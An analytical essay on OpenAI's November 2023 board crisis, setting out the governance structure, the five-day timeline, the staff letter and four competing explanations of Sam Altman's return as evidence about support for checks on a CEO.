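# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis as evidence on employee and investor support for checks on a CEO

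## OpenAI's structure and the five days of November 2023

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and OpenAI's main investors pressed for Altman's return. By the following Tuesday night, he had his job back under a new board.

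Altman's removal remains the best-known attempt to use a check on the head of a leading AI company. A check is a power, held by someone other than the chief executive, to investigate, block or remove the chief executive. While touring the world in 2023, Altman presented OpenAI's structure as a safeguard against reckless development, and in June he told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, after his return. By then the board had fired him, and OpenAI's employees and investors had undone the decision. This one episode has been treated as important evidence of whether employees and investors reward or punish attempts to restrain an AI company's leader. How strong that evidence is depends partly on the board's legal position at the outset.

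### The charity and the company beneath it

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of other Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs set up OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015 as a charity. It had no shares and so no shareholders. The founding certificate, part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with the California attorney general, dedicated the charity's property irrevocably to its purposes and ruled out running it for anyone's private gain. The founders had pledged $1 billion, but by OpenAI's own account only about $130 million arrived. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* attributes OpenAI's next step to that shortfall and to the price of computing power and skilled staff.

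In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary, called a "capped-profit" company because it limited investors' returns to 100 times the money they put in. A later rule change would have raised the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit parent, whose board controlled the whole group. OpenAI could also reinvest all its profits and pay investors nothing until it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology.

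Microsoft had committed more than $10 billion to OpenAI but held no board seat. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* noted that a backer of that size normally asks for a seat and gets one. Shareholders can usually vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that OpenAI's investors could not.

OpenAI had put these terms in writing, so none of them could claim surprise. One version of the terms appears in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a holding company whose members included employees. A notice at the front warns members that the company "may never make a profit" and that its duty to the mission comes before any obligation to earn one. Members also needed the company's consent to transfer their stakes.

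*Not For Private Gain*, a 2025 open letter critical of OpenAI's later plans to restructure, says that under the old structure the nonprofit had full management control of the commercial company. OpenAI replaced that structure in a recapitalisation completed in October 2025. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, describes a foundation that still controls the business but now also holds shares in it, worth about $130 billion at the time.

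### Three powers in the bylaws

The bylaws that OpenAI filed with its registration gave the directors all three kinds of check.

Investigating was the mildest of the board's options. Every director had the right to examine the charity's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, without needing a majority vote.

Blocking a chief executive's decision took more votes. The chief executive ran the business "subject to control of the Board", so the directors could overrule a decision they disliked. They also had to approve the top executives' pay and be given a vote on any sale of substantially all the assets.

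The board's bluntest power was to remove officers. The bylaws let it dismiss any officer, with or without cause, subject only to any rights under the officer's employment contract.

People can support some of these powers and oppose others. An engineer might welcome an inquiry into how the chief executive treats colleagues, accept that the board may delay a product, and still sign a letter against a dismissal that puts the company's future in doubt. An investor might hold the same views. The events of November 2023 are mainly evidence about attitudes to removal, so any claim about support for checks in general needs further argument.

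The board could act with so little warning because of its rules for removing directors and the chief executive. In an ordinary company, shareholders can replace the directors. A nonprofit has no shareholders, though it may have voting members who choose the board. At OpenAI the directors were the only members, so they elected and removed each other. A majority of them, acting as members, could remove a director by written consent, without a meeting, advance notice or a reason. Dismissing the chief executive required a decision by the board, which had stricter rules. The directors had to either hold a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to every director if the notice went by phone or email, or all sign a written consent. But a majority could still dismiss the chief executive without a meeting or advance notice if they first used written consent to remove the chief executive and any ally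 from the board. The remaining directors, now the entire board, could then sign a unanimous consent to the dismissal.

That reading relies on the bylaws as they stood in August 2017. They cap the board at seven members, but The Economist counted eight directors two years later, so OpenAI had either amended the bylaws by then or was not following them. Still, The Economist also describes a board whose majority could add or remove members at will and which was "answerable only to itself".

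### How four directors became a majority

The board could use this power only if enough directors voted for it. The BBC noted that several directors had left over the years, often citing conflicts of interest. The departures that mattered most were those of Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, Shivon Zilis, a technology investor, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Four votes would have been a minority on a board of nine, but were a majority of the six directors who remained after those three left.

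Three of the six directors were OpenAI executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors, who neither worked for OpenAI nor had financial ties to it: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If the executives voted together, neither group could remove anyone or choose a new director without a vote from the other.

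The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted on the day of Altman's return, thought this explained why the directors had failed to fill the empty seats, because each side could see that the next appointment might settle control for good. Gwern also thought Altman's displeasure at a paper Toner had co-written was a pretext for expelling her. Her removal would have given him a temporary majority of three to two, enough to appoint a friendly director and then more. He would have had that majority only if Sutskever voted with him, and the motive is Gwern's inference. Sutskever later testified that he had at one point expressed support for Toner's leaving the board.

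Sutskever was also the director whose vote made the removal possible. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports his testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. He said under oath that he had been waiting for a board on which most members were not obviously friendly with Altman, and that removing him had not seemed feasible before the run of departures. The board therefore had the formal power to remove Altman from the start, but for much of that time it lacked the votes.

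### From Thursday night to Tuesday night

The board voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Late that evening Sutskever told Altman that the directors wanted to talk to him at noon the next day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only other executive who knew what was coming, because she was to take over. These details come from *‘I’ve never seen anything like this’* in The Irish Times, a Financial Times reconstruction of the weekend produced while events were still unfolding.

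At about noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, Altman learned on a video call with the four directors that he had been fired. The news became public within minutes. The Economist reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had heard only a few minutes before Altman. The one reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its public statement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said had hindered the board in doing its job. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship. OpenAI said he would stay on as an employee reporting to the new chief executive, but he resigned within hours. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

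On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff by email that there had been no "malfeasance" and attributed the decision to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital led investors in pressing the board to reverse it. The press reported that day that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but then missed the deadline for a deal. That weekend the directors also held brief talks about merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever, who opposed the merger, testified that he did not know which side had approached the other first, and that practical obstacles on Anthropic's side soon ended the talks.

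On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days earlier, planned to rehire them both, and some investors treated Altman's return as almost certain. But a late-afternoon deadline passed without agreement. That night Sutskever told the staff that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would be interim chief executive, the company's third chief executive in three days. Nadella announced soon afterward that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

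On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. By the end of the day, about 97 per cent of the company's 770 or so employees had signed it. They included Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman four days before and now publicly apologised for his part in it.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. (Accounts that give the 22nd usually use a time zone further east.) The initial board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep a seat.

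### Why the removal is a strong test

In an ordinary company, an observer would learn little from a reversal like this, because shareholders hold the votes, directors owe them a duty, and a board that angers them can expect to lose. OpenAI's founders had removed that mechanism. The board had full legal power to dismiss Altman and no duty to maximise anyone's return, and its independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Staff and investors, rather than a court, regulator or shareholder meeting, overturned the decision, using their ability to withhold labour, money and computing power or take them elsewhere.

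OpenAI's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which is hard to apply in a boardroom. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the directors still owed the usual duties of people who run a nonprofit corporation, including loyalty, which normally requires freedom from conflicts of interest. The lawyers saw no apparent breach, unless the directors had acted mainly to entrench themselves as a bloc of "effective altruists". Many followers of the effective altruism movement regard advanced AI as a grave danger, and the Financial Times described Toner and McCauley as adherents. The suspicion that they acted as a bloc had some effect on how people received the removal, but it does not weaken the board's legal power.

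Some investors understood the terms. Within minutes of the announcement, one told the Financial Times that this was how OpenAI was meant to operate, even if the damage proved severe. Investors became dismayed and then angry as they looked for a clear reason and did not get one.

The anger at the removal is ambiguous evidence about support for checks on a CEO. The board used its power suddenly and explained almost nothing, so people who opposed the removal might have been rejecting the check itself, the way these four directors handled it, or the prospect of losing a great deal of money. The outcome supports a narrower conclusion fairly well, which is that complete legal authority over a chief executive was not enough to make a dismissal last a week.

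### Where the sworn evidence comes from

Most of the sworn evidence about these events comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury rejected the claims on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on their merits (Fortune, 2026).

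A magistrate judge ruled Altman's removal relevant to Musk's lawsuit, although Musk was not suing over it. The ruling let lawyers question the people involved under oath and obtain their messages and memos. Jurors heard from Toner and McCauley, and saw a text exchange from the days of the crisis in which Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

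Lawyers on both sides chose which evidence to show the jury, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that each side accused the other of self-interest. Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI, and had asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, so his lawyers had a strong incentive to present testimony that Altman was untrustworthy. OpenAI's lawyers, who called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor, had an equally strong incentive to make the directors look hasty and inexperienced. The witnesses had interests too. Sutskever testified that he still held a financial stake in OpenAI, that its value had risen since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

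## Four readings of Altman's return

People who agree about what happened in those five days disagree about why, and so about what the reversal shows. They give four main explanations. The punishment reading is that staff and investors turned against the board because it had tried to check a chief executive who was making them successful. The handling reading is that they objected to a sudden, unexplained dismissal and would have accepted one that the directors had prepared and justified. The pressure reading is that money, fear and the need to act together would have produced the staff letter whatever its signers thought about checks. The accountability reading is that staff and investors were themselves checking a board that answered to nobody, and that oversight at OpenAI became stronger as a result. Few people hold only one of these views, and more than one may be partly true.

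### The punishment reading

Two of the directors who voted for the removal came to a version of this view. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, both with some hope that OpenAI's way of governing itself could become a model for other AI companies. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, an essay for The Economist, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if self-governance could work anywhere, it should have worked at a company controlled by a charity's board. Because it failed there, they want governments to regulate. According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they stood by the dismissal and saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs.

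Toner and McCauley's inference depends on OpenAI having been the best case, which it was mainly on paper. The directors had strong legal powers, but the board had empty seats, and the company relied heavily on Microsoft for computing power and paid its staff partly in claims on future profit. Toner and McCauley also had a reason to attribute their defeat to incentives rather than to their own mistakes.

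Charlie Warzel reached a similar conclusion in The Atlantic when Altman returned, in an article headlined "The Money Always Wins". He thought Microsoft stood to gain however the dispute ended, because it would keep its access to the technology if OpenAI survived and could hire the people who had built it if the company fell apart.

OpenAI's warning to investors should have kept away anyone who would later fight the board over money. In her Project Syndicate column *In AI, Capital Wins Again*, Columbia legal scholar Katharina Pistor argued that it did not deter Microsoft because the company cared less about dividends than about OpenAI's products and the people developing them. A cap on profits does little to restrain such an investor. Pistor predicted that Microsoft would end up "calling the shots" because Altman owed it his job. The punishment reading doesn't require that claim, since staff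 and investors could defeat every future check on Altman without Microsoft controlling OpenAI.

The most detailed account of the mechanism is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way market pressure erodes a company's social commitments. They had in mind a public company with many small shareholders. When a bidder offers a high price and plans to run the company less scrupulously, each shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the result, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Directors who foresee this drop the commitments first to keep the bidder away. The usual remedy is to shift power from shareholders to the board.

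The chapter argues that OpenAI had guarded against the wrong people. The company had promised a share of future profits to its employees and to Microsoft, and it also relied on them for things it could not easily replace. The chapter calls people and companies in this position "superstakeholders". A superstakeholder who dislikes a decision can stop the company's work, while an ordinary shareholder can sue or sell. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. The chapter suggests that the directors may have misjudged the danger because they had no shareholders to warn them and were far from the company's daily work. It predicts that governance structures like OpenAI's will keep failing, though it acknowledges that its account of what happened inside the company is speculation.

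*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites Gad Weiss's point that venture funds often pay in stages, which lets them use the next payment as leverage against spending on safety. Weiss adds that a founder whom the company badly needs can block a safety policy alone.

### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A board can have a great deal of formal authority but little real authority.

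In their model, a principal (such as a board) has the right to choose a project, and an agent (the management) proposes one. Both spend effort finding out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent succeeds, she accepts the agent's favourite, because choosing blind could turn out much worse. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose, for illustration, that a board understands one decision in five and the management nine in ten. Management then has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of decisions, although the board could overrule it on every one.

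The model also explains why a board might let this happen. Its expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to the board of its own favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that value it can expect from the management's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of finding out. When the two sides want nearly the same things, *α* is close to 1, the board loses little by deferring, and it has less reason to pay for information of its own. If their aims later diverge, the board starts from a position of ignorance.

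This fits OpenAI before the crisis rather well. Fried and Reiter cite reporting that the board did not know the company had released ChatGPT until afterwards. It fits the removal less well. In November 2023 the directors overruled management, and they lost because the staff could quit. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model, in which no decision by the principal makes the agent worse off than doing nothing. They note that a right to quit would arise naturally in a version where the principal's choice could leave the agent much worse off.

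An older idea from the economist Herbert Simon fits the events better. Simon held that a worker accepts a boss's authority only over a limited set of possible orders, which he called the worker's "area of acceptance". Altman's removal fell outside that area for OpenAI's staff. People who hold the punishment reading think staff would have rejected any dismissal of Altman, while those who hold the handling reading think staff might have accepted one carried out differently.

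### The handling reading

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, in which the directors had come to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. On the handling reading, Altman returned because of this failure, which the directors could have avoided.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2024. He thought the directors had meant well and did not deserve hatred, and that they were wrong to dismiss Altman, though not obviously or unreasonably so. But he said that even if they had been right, they owed everyone with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation. His opinion carries some weight because he was one of the employees whose behaviour is in question, and he criticised the directors without denying that they had a proper role in judging the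 chief executive.

The best support for this view is that investors grew angrier as the board failed to explain itself. Staff had little more information, and the chief operating officer had assured them that there had been no malfeasance, which ruled out the explanations outsiders would have found easiest to accept. Employees were therefore weighing a visible, immediate threat to their company against a complaint they could not assess. Even someone who strongly favoured checks on chief executives could have signed the employee letter in that position.

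The events of those five days cannot prove that staff would have accepted a better-handled dismissal, because the directors never tried one. Preparation would also have carried a risk. The directors had four votes out of six, so a single change of mind would have left them without a majority, and anyone they consulted might have warned Altman. If a board needs surprise to win but must give it up to explain itself properly, then better handling was never an option. In that case, the handling reading would have the same practical implications as the punishment reading.

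### The pressure reading

The letter signed by about 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees is a flawed measure of their opinion. They signed it in the middle of a negotiation, in view of colleagues and managers, when Microsoft was offering everyone a job and the value of their equity was in doubt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering whether to value their own stakes at zero. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in their 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, reported that some people who hesitated to sign received imploring calls and messages from colleagues.

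An employee who privately thinks the directors were right may still sign the letter. If few of her colleagues sign, she can refuse with little risk, because the company will carry on. If nearly all of them sign and then leave, she will be left at a nearly empty company with equity worth very little. The letter only threatens resignation, so signing doesn't commit her to leaving. Once she expects most of the others to sign, signing is the safer choice, and her signature makes the next person's decision easier.

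Small differences in opinion can produce very large differences in the number of signatures. Suppose 40 per cent of a company's staff will sign a letter out of conviction, another 30 per cent will sign once a third of their colleagues have, and the last 30 per cent will sign once two-thirds have. The first group is large enough to bring in the second, which raises the total to 70 per cent and brings in the third, so everyone signs. If only 30 per cent had signed out of conviction, nobody else would have joined them. An observer who saw only the totals, 100 per cent and 30 per cent, would think the two companies had opposite values.

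Holders of the punishment reading can accept almost all of this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that checks fail because of the same financial pressures. A director about to vote on a dismissal may not care whether staff will revolt from conviction or from fear for their savings, but the difference matters to anyone designing a company, because pay is easier to change than belief. The chapter predicts that employees on plain salaries would prefer stability to risky growth, and it discusses replacing some ordinary equity with shares that pay out only if the company meets safety goals. It also notes that safety is hard to measure, that whoever measures it gains power over everyone's pay, and that a typical award pays out after three years, while the worst dangers may take much longer to appear.

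The pressure reading adds less to an explanation of the investors' behavior. They had put in money and did not want to lose it, which is enough to explain why they lobbied for Altman without assuming hidden motives.

### The accountability reading

Altman made the case against the old board in a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He said that boards should have a lot of power, but that the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". He wanted OpenAI's board to answer to the world as a whole, as far as practical. Altman had a motive to criticize people who had just tried to dismiss him, and the year before he had cited the same board's power over him as a safeguard, but he described the directors' legal position accurately.

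The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas, who had no stake in Altman's career, made the same complaint in IAI's *We need to democratize AI*. They found it alarming that four people could decide the fate of a company and its staff while explaining themselves only in vague terms. They wanted governance with a better claim to represent humanity, and did not conclude that Microsoft, the largest investor, and the employees were the right people to supervise the board.

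Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, make the most developed argument. They call directors like OpenAI's "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and may override investors for the sake of a mission. Investors cannot replace these guardians, and a company has no good way to reward them for success at a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Fried and Reiter think guardians may do too much, harming investors and setting back their own cause. This adds to the usual worry, which Toner and McCauley share, that guardians will be too weak to resist commercial pressure.

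The main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts, divestment by several American states and years of litigation followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever let the Israeli licensee keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

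Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman's removal nearly wiped out the investors, he came back, and the researchers who seemed most concerned with safety eventually left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. They recount that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was a defensible statement of the law given OpenAI's charter, but an employee who heard it might understandably want someone to restrain the board.

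This is a comparison of two cases, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, and the second does not show quite what they want it to. At OpenAI most of the threatened harm came through the reaction to the removal. If staff had stayed and investors had waited, a change of chief executive need not have endangered the company. Toner and McCauley cite the departure of safety staff too, as evidence of what happens after a check fails. Fried and Reiter count much the same loss as part of the price of having used one. (Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, and among the many people the two thank for comments is Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.)

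Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, questioned the view that the directors didn't care whether the company survived. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he pointed out that when nearly everyone threatened to leave, the directors gave up their seats and restored Altman to save the company. He took this as proof of their good faith. It also suggests that the old board answered to its staff in practice, whatever its legal position.

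The claim that oversight then improved needs separate evidence, and at the time its supporters offered mostly statements of intent. Fortune (2023) reported that December that Bret Taylor, the new chairman, had set out to build "a qualified and diverse board" and improve governance procedures. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the new board's first step had been to commission an outside review of the events behind the dismissal. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not shared the resulting report inside or outside the company. Fried and Reiter think the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025 largely reproduces the old one, so the same kind of crisis could happen again.

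Satya Nadella's first response gives this reading some support. Within hours of the removal, he said that Microsoft was "committed to our partnership, and to Mira and the team" (Fortune, 2023). The board had chosen Mira Murati as interim chief executive, so at first Microsoft did not publicly reject the board's right to choose. But Microsoft's shares had fallen 1.7 per cent on the news, a loss of nearly $47 billion in market value, and Nadella would have wanted to reassure shareholders whatever he thought of the directors. By the next day, Microsoft was pressing for Altman's return.

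Both sides say they were defending supervision. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the decision had been about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company", and that she and her colleagues had not meant to slow OpenAI's work. Almost nobody in the dispute spoke against checks as such, so what people said in favour of oversight is a poor guide to which reading is right, and their later conduct is a better one.

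### What each reading predicts

Each explanation implies predictions about events after November 2023. The people quoted above made some of the predictions below, and the others follow from their positions.

| Reading | Later removals | Later staff behaviour | Later investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Staff and investors reverse even well-explained dismissals of successful chief executives, and boards stop attempting them | Staff oppose milder checks too, and few protest when a company weakens them | Investors favour companies whose chief executive is hard to remove |
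| Handling | Dismissals hold when the board gives reasons, has a willing successor and wins support early | Staff accept inquiries and limits when they can see the grounds for them | Investors keep funding companies with strong boards, but ask for notice and clear procedures |
| Pressure | Dismissals hold where staff have little money at risk and no joint offer of jobs elsewhere | Staff express more support for checks when doing so is private or cheap | Investors follow expected returns and pay little attention to governance |
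| Accountability | Boards that answer to someone can dismiss a chief executive and keep the staff | Staff object to unaccountable power in a chief executive as well as in a board | Investors accept checks on a chief executive if they can replace the people who exercise them |

Fried and Reiter expect few companies to copy a board that investors cannot remove, but this forecast fits both the accountability and punishment readings, so it does not help to choose between them. At the AI company Anthropic, trustees who guard the company's mission can choose directors, but a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss the trustees. Investors might want such a clause because nobody should hold unaccountable power, as the accountability reading holds, or so that no check can ever cost them much, as the punishment reading holds.

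### How far the staff letter can settle the matter

The letter does little to separate some of these explanations, as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows. Under the rule, the new odds of one hypothesis against another equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. The figures that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

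Suppose a letter like the one of 20 November was 90 per cent likely if the punishment reading is correct and 80 per cent likely if the handling reading is correct. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. Someone who initially thought the two readings equally probable would then put the punishment reading at about 53 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would take 19 independent pieces of evidence of the same strength. The hundreds of signatures are not independent, because people signed knowing that their colleagues were signing too.

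On the pressure reading, the letter was about equally likely whether or not the signers approved of checks on a CEO. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the letter should hardly change anyone's estimate of what the staff believed.

The letter is strong evidence against a different hypothesis, that employees would accept the board's use of its powers because the company's documents provided for it. OpenAI's founders seem to have assumed this. If such a letter had only a 5 per cent chance under that assumption, the likelihood ratio in favour of the punishment reading would be 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, enough to turn even odds into a probability of about 95 per cent. The ratio for the handling reading would be 16, so the letter does little to distinguish between the two readings.

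It would be easier to tell the punishment reading from the handling reading if the board of a comparable AI company dismissed its chief executive, gave detailed reasons, had a successor ready, and kept its staff. If that outcome had a 20 per cent chance on the punishment reading and a 70 per cent chance on the handling reading, it would be much stronger evidence than the letter. Starting from even odds, the two pieces of evidence together would lower the probability of the punishment reading to about 24 per cent.

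### Where the readings part

The clearest test between the punishment and handling readings is therefore a prepared dismissal of a successful and popular chief executive. If staff accept the loss of a failing or disgraced leader, that is very weak evidence for any one reading, because holders of all four would expect it.

Employees' reactions to milder checks offer a second test. If employees dislike any restraint on a leader they admire, they should also resist outside investigations, product delays and independent safety committees. If they disliked only how the directors behaved in November 2023, many should support such measures, and some should complain when a company abandons them.

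Separating the punishment reading from the pressure reading requires asking the same question of people in different circumstances, such as employees who have already sold much of their equity, former employees with less to lose, and people who can answer without a manager watching. If these groups are as hostile to checks as the signers appeared to be, pressure cannot explain much of the letter. Former employees are an imperfect sample, though, because some left over the issues they would be asked about.

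The accountability reading is most open to challenge on consistency. People who objected to four directors answering only to themselves should also object when a chief executive gains influence over the board that supervises him. If they accept that, their objection in 2023 was to who held the power rather than to its lack of accountability.

Total investment in OpenAI after Altman's return does little to distinguish the four readings, because investors would have put money into a fast-growing AI company under any of them. Their attitude to checks is more likely to show in whether they ask for board seats or votes on who can remove whom, and whether they will pay less for a company whose directors can dismiss its chief executive without asking them.

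## Why almost every employee signed the letter

About 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees signed the staff letter of 20 November 2023. They signed a particular text within a few hours, while a good deal of their own money was at risk, and some of their reasons may have had little to do with how a board should treat a chief executive. These circumstances matter because the letter is the usual evidence for the claim that employees rejected the board's check on Altman.

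### The text of the letter

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the letter in full. The signers objected first to "the process" by which the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board, which they said had jeopardized the company's work. They told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". They also accused the directors of giving no written evidence for their allegations, negotiating in bad faith, and replacing interim chief executive Mira Murati against the company's interests. They wrote that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

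None of these complaints is about the board's power to dismiss a chief executive, so an employee could agree with all of them and still want OpenAI's board to have that power. The signers wanted all the current directors to resign, but they still wanted independent directors. They asked for "two new lead independent directors" to take over and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former OpenAI director who had left the board before the crisis.

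This counts against the most extreme form of the punishment reading, in which staff wanted nobody above Altman, but it doesn't show much enthusiasm for supervising him. The signers complained that they had seen no evidence, but they did not ask for an inquiry, and they wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated whatever the facts turned out to be. They also left it unclear whether the two men would get back their board seats as well as their jobs. On a board of Altman, Brockman and two independent directors, the independent directors could not have outvoted the executives.

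During the crisis, the board did receive a request for a milder check, from a group who described themselves as former OpenAI employees. Their appeal, which Gizmodo published, asked the directors to widen the investigation under Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, to invite private statements from people who had left, and to protect the identities of those who came forward. The staff could have added a similar request to their own letter without weakening its other demands.

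It is also unclear how much of the letter the employees wrote themselves. Much of it describes negotiations between the directors and OpenAI's executives that most of the signers had not attended. Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, wrote that day that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft it (Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*). She did not name the firm. If she was right, the letter partly reflects what investors wanted employees to sign.

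The most damaging line in the letter was the remark about destroying the company. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said Toner made it in response to executives' warnings of collapse, and recalled that she had put it even more bluntly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. Most employees read the remark in the letter, without the argument that had led to it.

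### From 500 signatures to 747

Reporters first counted about 500 names on the Monday morning. The journalist Kara Swisher, whose post appears in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), reported 505 out of 700 employees. Later reports put the total staff at about 770, which would make 505 names 66 per cent of the company instead of 72. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* recorded more than 650 signatures at 11:45 a.m., more than 700 at 2:11 p.m. and 737 at 6:58 p.m. By the end of the day the count had reached 747 out of 770, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report. Some of the 23 people who did not sign may have been ill or on leave.

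The speed of the signing matters more than the small disagreements over numbers. The letter mentions Microsoft's new research subsidiary, so its text must have been finished after Satya Nadella announced the subsidiary at around midnight in San Francisco. Maginative's times are probably Eastern, since Engadget had a similar count at 2:33 p.m. Eastern. In that case, some 650 people signed in less than nine hours, nearly all of them before the normal working day began in California. They had little chance to weigh the case for the removal, even if the board had given them one.

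Employees could also watch the total rise, because their colleagues were posting it. The Decoder first reported about 650 signatures, citing Lilian Weng, an OpenAI employee, and then raised the figure to 730, citing her colleague Will Depue. Anyone still undecided on Monday afternoon knew that nine in ten colleagues had already signed.

### What the removal did to employees' money

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which were claims on its future profits. The value of the units rose and fell with OpenAI's valuation, and holders could not sell them freely. Their main chance to sell was a tender offer, in which outside investors buy from employees at a set price.

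A share sale was under way when the board acted. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to end at the beginning of December and, as Shontell pointed out, the money had not yet been paid. She thought the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. The technology news site The Information spoke to three former employees who had planned to sell. By the Saturday, they expected the sale to fail or go ahead at a lower price.

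That night The Information reported that the tender now looked safe, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. So employees had good reason to connect Altman's return with their own payout well before anyone asked them to sign a letter. After he was reinstated, The Information reported that the sale was back on track and that investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion is about $1.3 million each. The average for current staff would have been lower at that size of sale, since other holders could sell too.

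Business Insider interviewed current and former employees afterwards. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* reports its findings that base salaries typically started at $300,000 and that a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, with some people getting much more.

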